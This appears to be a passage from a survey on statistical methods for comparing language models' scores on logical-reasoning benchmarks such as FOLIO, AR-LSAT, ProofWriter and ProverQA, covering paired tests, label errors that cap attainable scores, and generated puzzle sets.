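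### Testing two methods on the same questions

When two methods answer the same questions, comparing their separate confidence intervals wastes information. Questions that both get right or both get wrong don't show which method is better, so *McNemar's test* uses only the questions on which they disagree.

Olausson and colleagues used this test on GPT-4's FOLIO results, where LINC scored 72.5% and chain-of-thought 75.3%. LINC alone was right on 24 questions, and chain-of-thought alone on 29. If the methods were equally good, each of these 53 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur 58% of the time (their *p* = 0.58). To meet the usual standard of *p* < 0.05, the split would have had to be at least 18 to 35, a difference of more than nine points in accuracy.

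The same counts give a 95% interval for the difference that runs from about 5 points in LINC's favor to about 11 points in chain-of-thought's favor, so the result doesn't show that the methods are equally good. Treating the scores as coming from separate sets of questions would widen the margin from ±7.8 to ±9.0 points. Pairing the scores by question narrowed the interval only a little because the methods often failed on different questions. It narrows the interval more when two models make mostly the same errors.

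Researchers need a different test to show that two scores are practically equal, one that checks whether the whole interval for the difference lies within a chosen margin. Ku used a 2-point margin to test whether prompt wording mattered. The 77-question exam was too small for this, but on the 1,037 questions, GPT-5's accuracy under three prompts was equivalent within that margin. The usual FOLIO and AR-LSAT test sets have less than a quarter as many questions.

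Testing many pairs also means that some differences will look significant by chance. Canoğlu and Qara compared their own solver-assisted method with six others on FOLIO and ProverQA, a newer benchmark, using five models. Of the 60 comparisons, 48 had *p* below 0.05, but only 25 remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

Averaging over models gives a more precise estimate. Their method's lead over Logic-LM on FOLIO was significant for only one of the five models, but the average lead was 5.3 points, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 8.5. This supports a claim about the five models as a group, not about each one. The interval may be slightly too narrow because the calculation resampled individual questions rather than whole stories.

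### Why a perfect reasoner wouldn't score 100%

Adding questions to a benchmark reduces sampling error but doesn't correct a faulty answer key. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* found 17 wrong labels among FOLIO's 202 validation conclusions, so a model that reasoned perfectly would match the key on only 185 and score 91.6%.

A score well above 91.6% on the uncorrected set would therefore be a warning sign. The model may have memorized the answers, learned the annotators' habits from FOLIO's training set, or made mistakes that happen to match those in the answer key. A more innocent explanation is that the researchers corrected the labels or removed the faulty questions, so it's worth checking which version of the set they used.

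Wrong labels also make the gaps between models look smaller. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and another 85%, and that mislabeled questions are no harder than the rest. The better model loses credit on more of the mislabeled questions, while the weaker one sometimes gains credit when its wrong answer matches the wrong label. If a wrong answer matches a wrong label half the time, the measured scores would be about 87.2% and 78.5%, a gap of 8.7 points instead of the true 10.

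### How much room is left on each benchmark?

**AR-LSAT has almost no room left to tell strong models apart.** The answer key has eight wrong answers and one question is mismatched, which leaves 221 sound questions out of 230, so a perfect reasoner would score about 96.1%. Kimi K2.5 scored 95.7%, or 220 correct answers, so a better model could gain only about one question. To reach *p* < 0.05, McNemar's test needs at least six questions that only one of the two models gets right, and it must be the same model each time. AR-LSAT therefore can't be used to show that another model reasons better than Kimi K2.5.

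Correcting the answer key wouldn't help much, because Kimi K2.5 could score 228 out of 229 on the corrected set if it also solved the eight relabeled questions. AR-LSAT can still distinguish Kimi K2.5 from weaker models. Kimi K2.5 answers 29 more questions correctly than DeepSeek-R1, a gap too large to attribute to chance even though the questions share passages.

**The best models in the table can still gain roughly 6 to 12 points on FOLIO.** The best score without a solver is 85.2%, and the exact ceiling for the 182-question set is unknown. At least five of the labels are wrong, so a perfect reasoner would score at most 97.3%. If it also lost credit on the 11 other questions that Olausson and colleagues judged faulty or ambiguous, it would score 91.2%.

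The top models' scores on FOLIO are too close to rank them. With chain-of-thought, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash are within five questions of each other. Grok leads GPT-5 Nano by 16 questions, which would be significant in a paired test if both models missed at least seven of the same questions. That seems likely, given how many of the remaining questions are faulty.

**GPT-5 Nano can still gain about 4 points on ProofWriter, and the other models can gain more.** The benchmark's labels are nearly all correct, and GPT-5 Nano reached 99.1% when a solver did the deduction, so the ceiling must be close to 100%. Sampling error is also easier to reduce here because the open-world test set has about 20,000 questions. Using all of them would narrow GPT-5 Nano's interval from ±2.6 points to ±0.3 if the questions were independent, and to about ±1.2 in the worst case, where a model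 gets either all or none of a theory's questions right. Researchers mostly use a few hundred questions to save money.

**Models trained on ParaRules have no room left to improve on it.** Without published scores or a count of the benchmark's faulty rewordings, it is unclear how much current prompted models could still improve.

Mistakes in the answer key don't explain all of the remaining errors on FOLIO and ProofWriter. Canoğlu and Qara also asked the models for a structured proof and a verdict, and used Prover9 to check each step. When the premises were enough to prove a statement true or false, the models still answered Unknown 19.7% of the time on FOLIO and 18.7% on ProofWriter. They rarely gave the opposite answer. Across these two benchmarks and ProverQA, 93% of the steps passed the check. The models mostly made valid deductions but stopped before reaching the conclusion.

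### Newer test sets

These models have more room to improve on ProverQA. A language model wrote its text, and a theorem prover checked the labels. Canoğlu and Qara used 210 questions from its hard section, which need six to nine steps and have 18.4 premises on average. With chain-of-thought, the five models scored between 59.0% and 71.9%. The highest achievable score is uncertain, because a prover can confirm that a label follows from the formulas, but the text may not match those formulas, as happened in ParaRules.

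A more general solution is to generate new problems as needed. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) surveys several test sets that do this. ZebraLogic and Enigmata, which has 36 types of puzzle, generate problems of adjustable difficulty and use a program to check the answers. AutoLogi also generates its puzzles automatically, and NPHardEval periodically replaces its questions to make memorized answers less useful.

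Generated puzzles address both limits on comparing scores. Researchers can produce enough questions to make the interval as narrow as they like, and exact checking removes most errors in the answer key. When models get close to 100%, researchers can make the puzzles larger, and Sun and Meel note that accuracy drops as the number of constraints and the size of the search increase. The wording can still introduce errors. SATBench, for example, starts from random logical formulas and has a language model turn each part into an English sentence. If a sentence is mistranslated, a label that is correct for the formula can be wrong for the puzzle.

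Tests that involve whole proofs can also separate models that score alike on short questions. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), checking one proof can mean solving dozens or hundreds of small logic problems without a mistake. In one of its tests, GPT-4o scored 2%, o3-mini 36% and o3 83%. On a harder variant, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 93% to 75%, while the scores of the top two Gemini models hardly changed. Given the margins of error, some models in the first test are still too close to rank by score alone, such as DeepSeek-R1 (78 ± 5%) and o3 (83 ± 4%).
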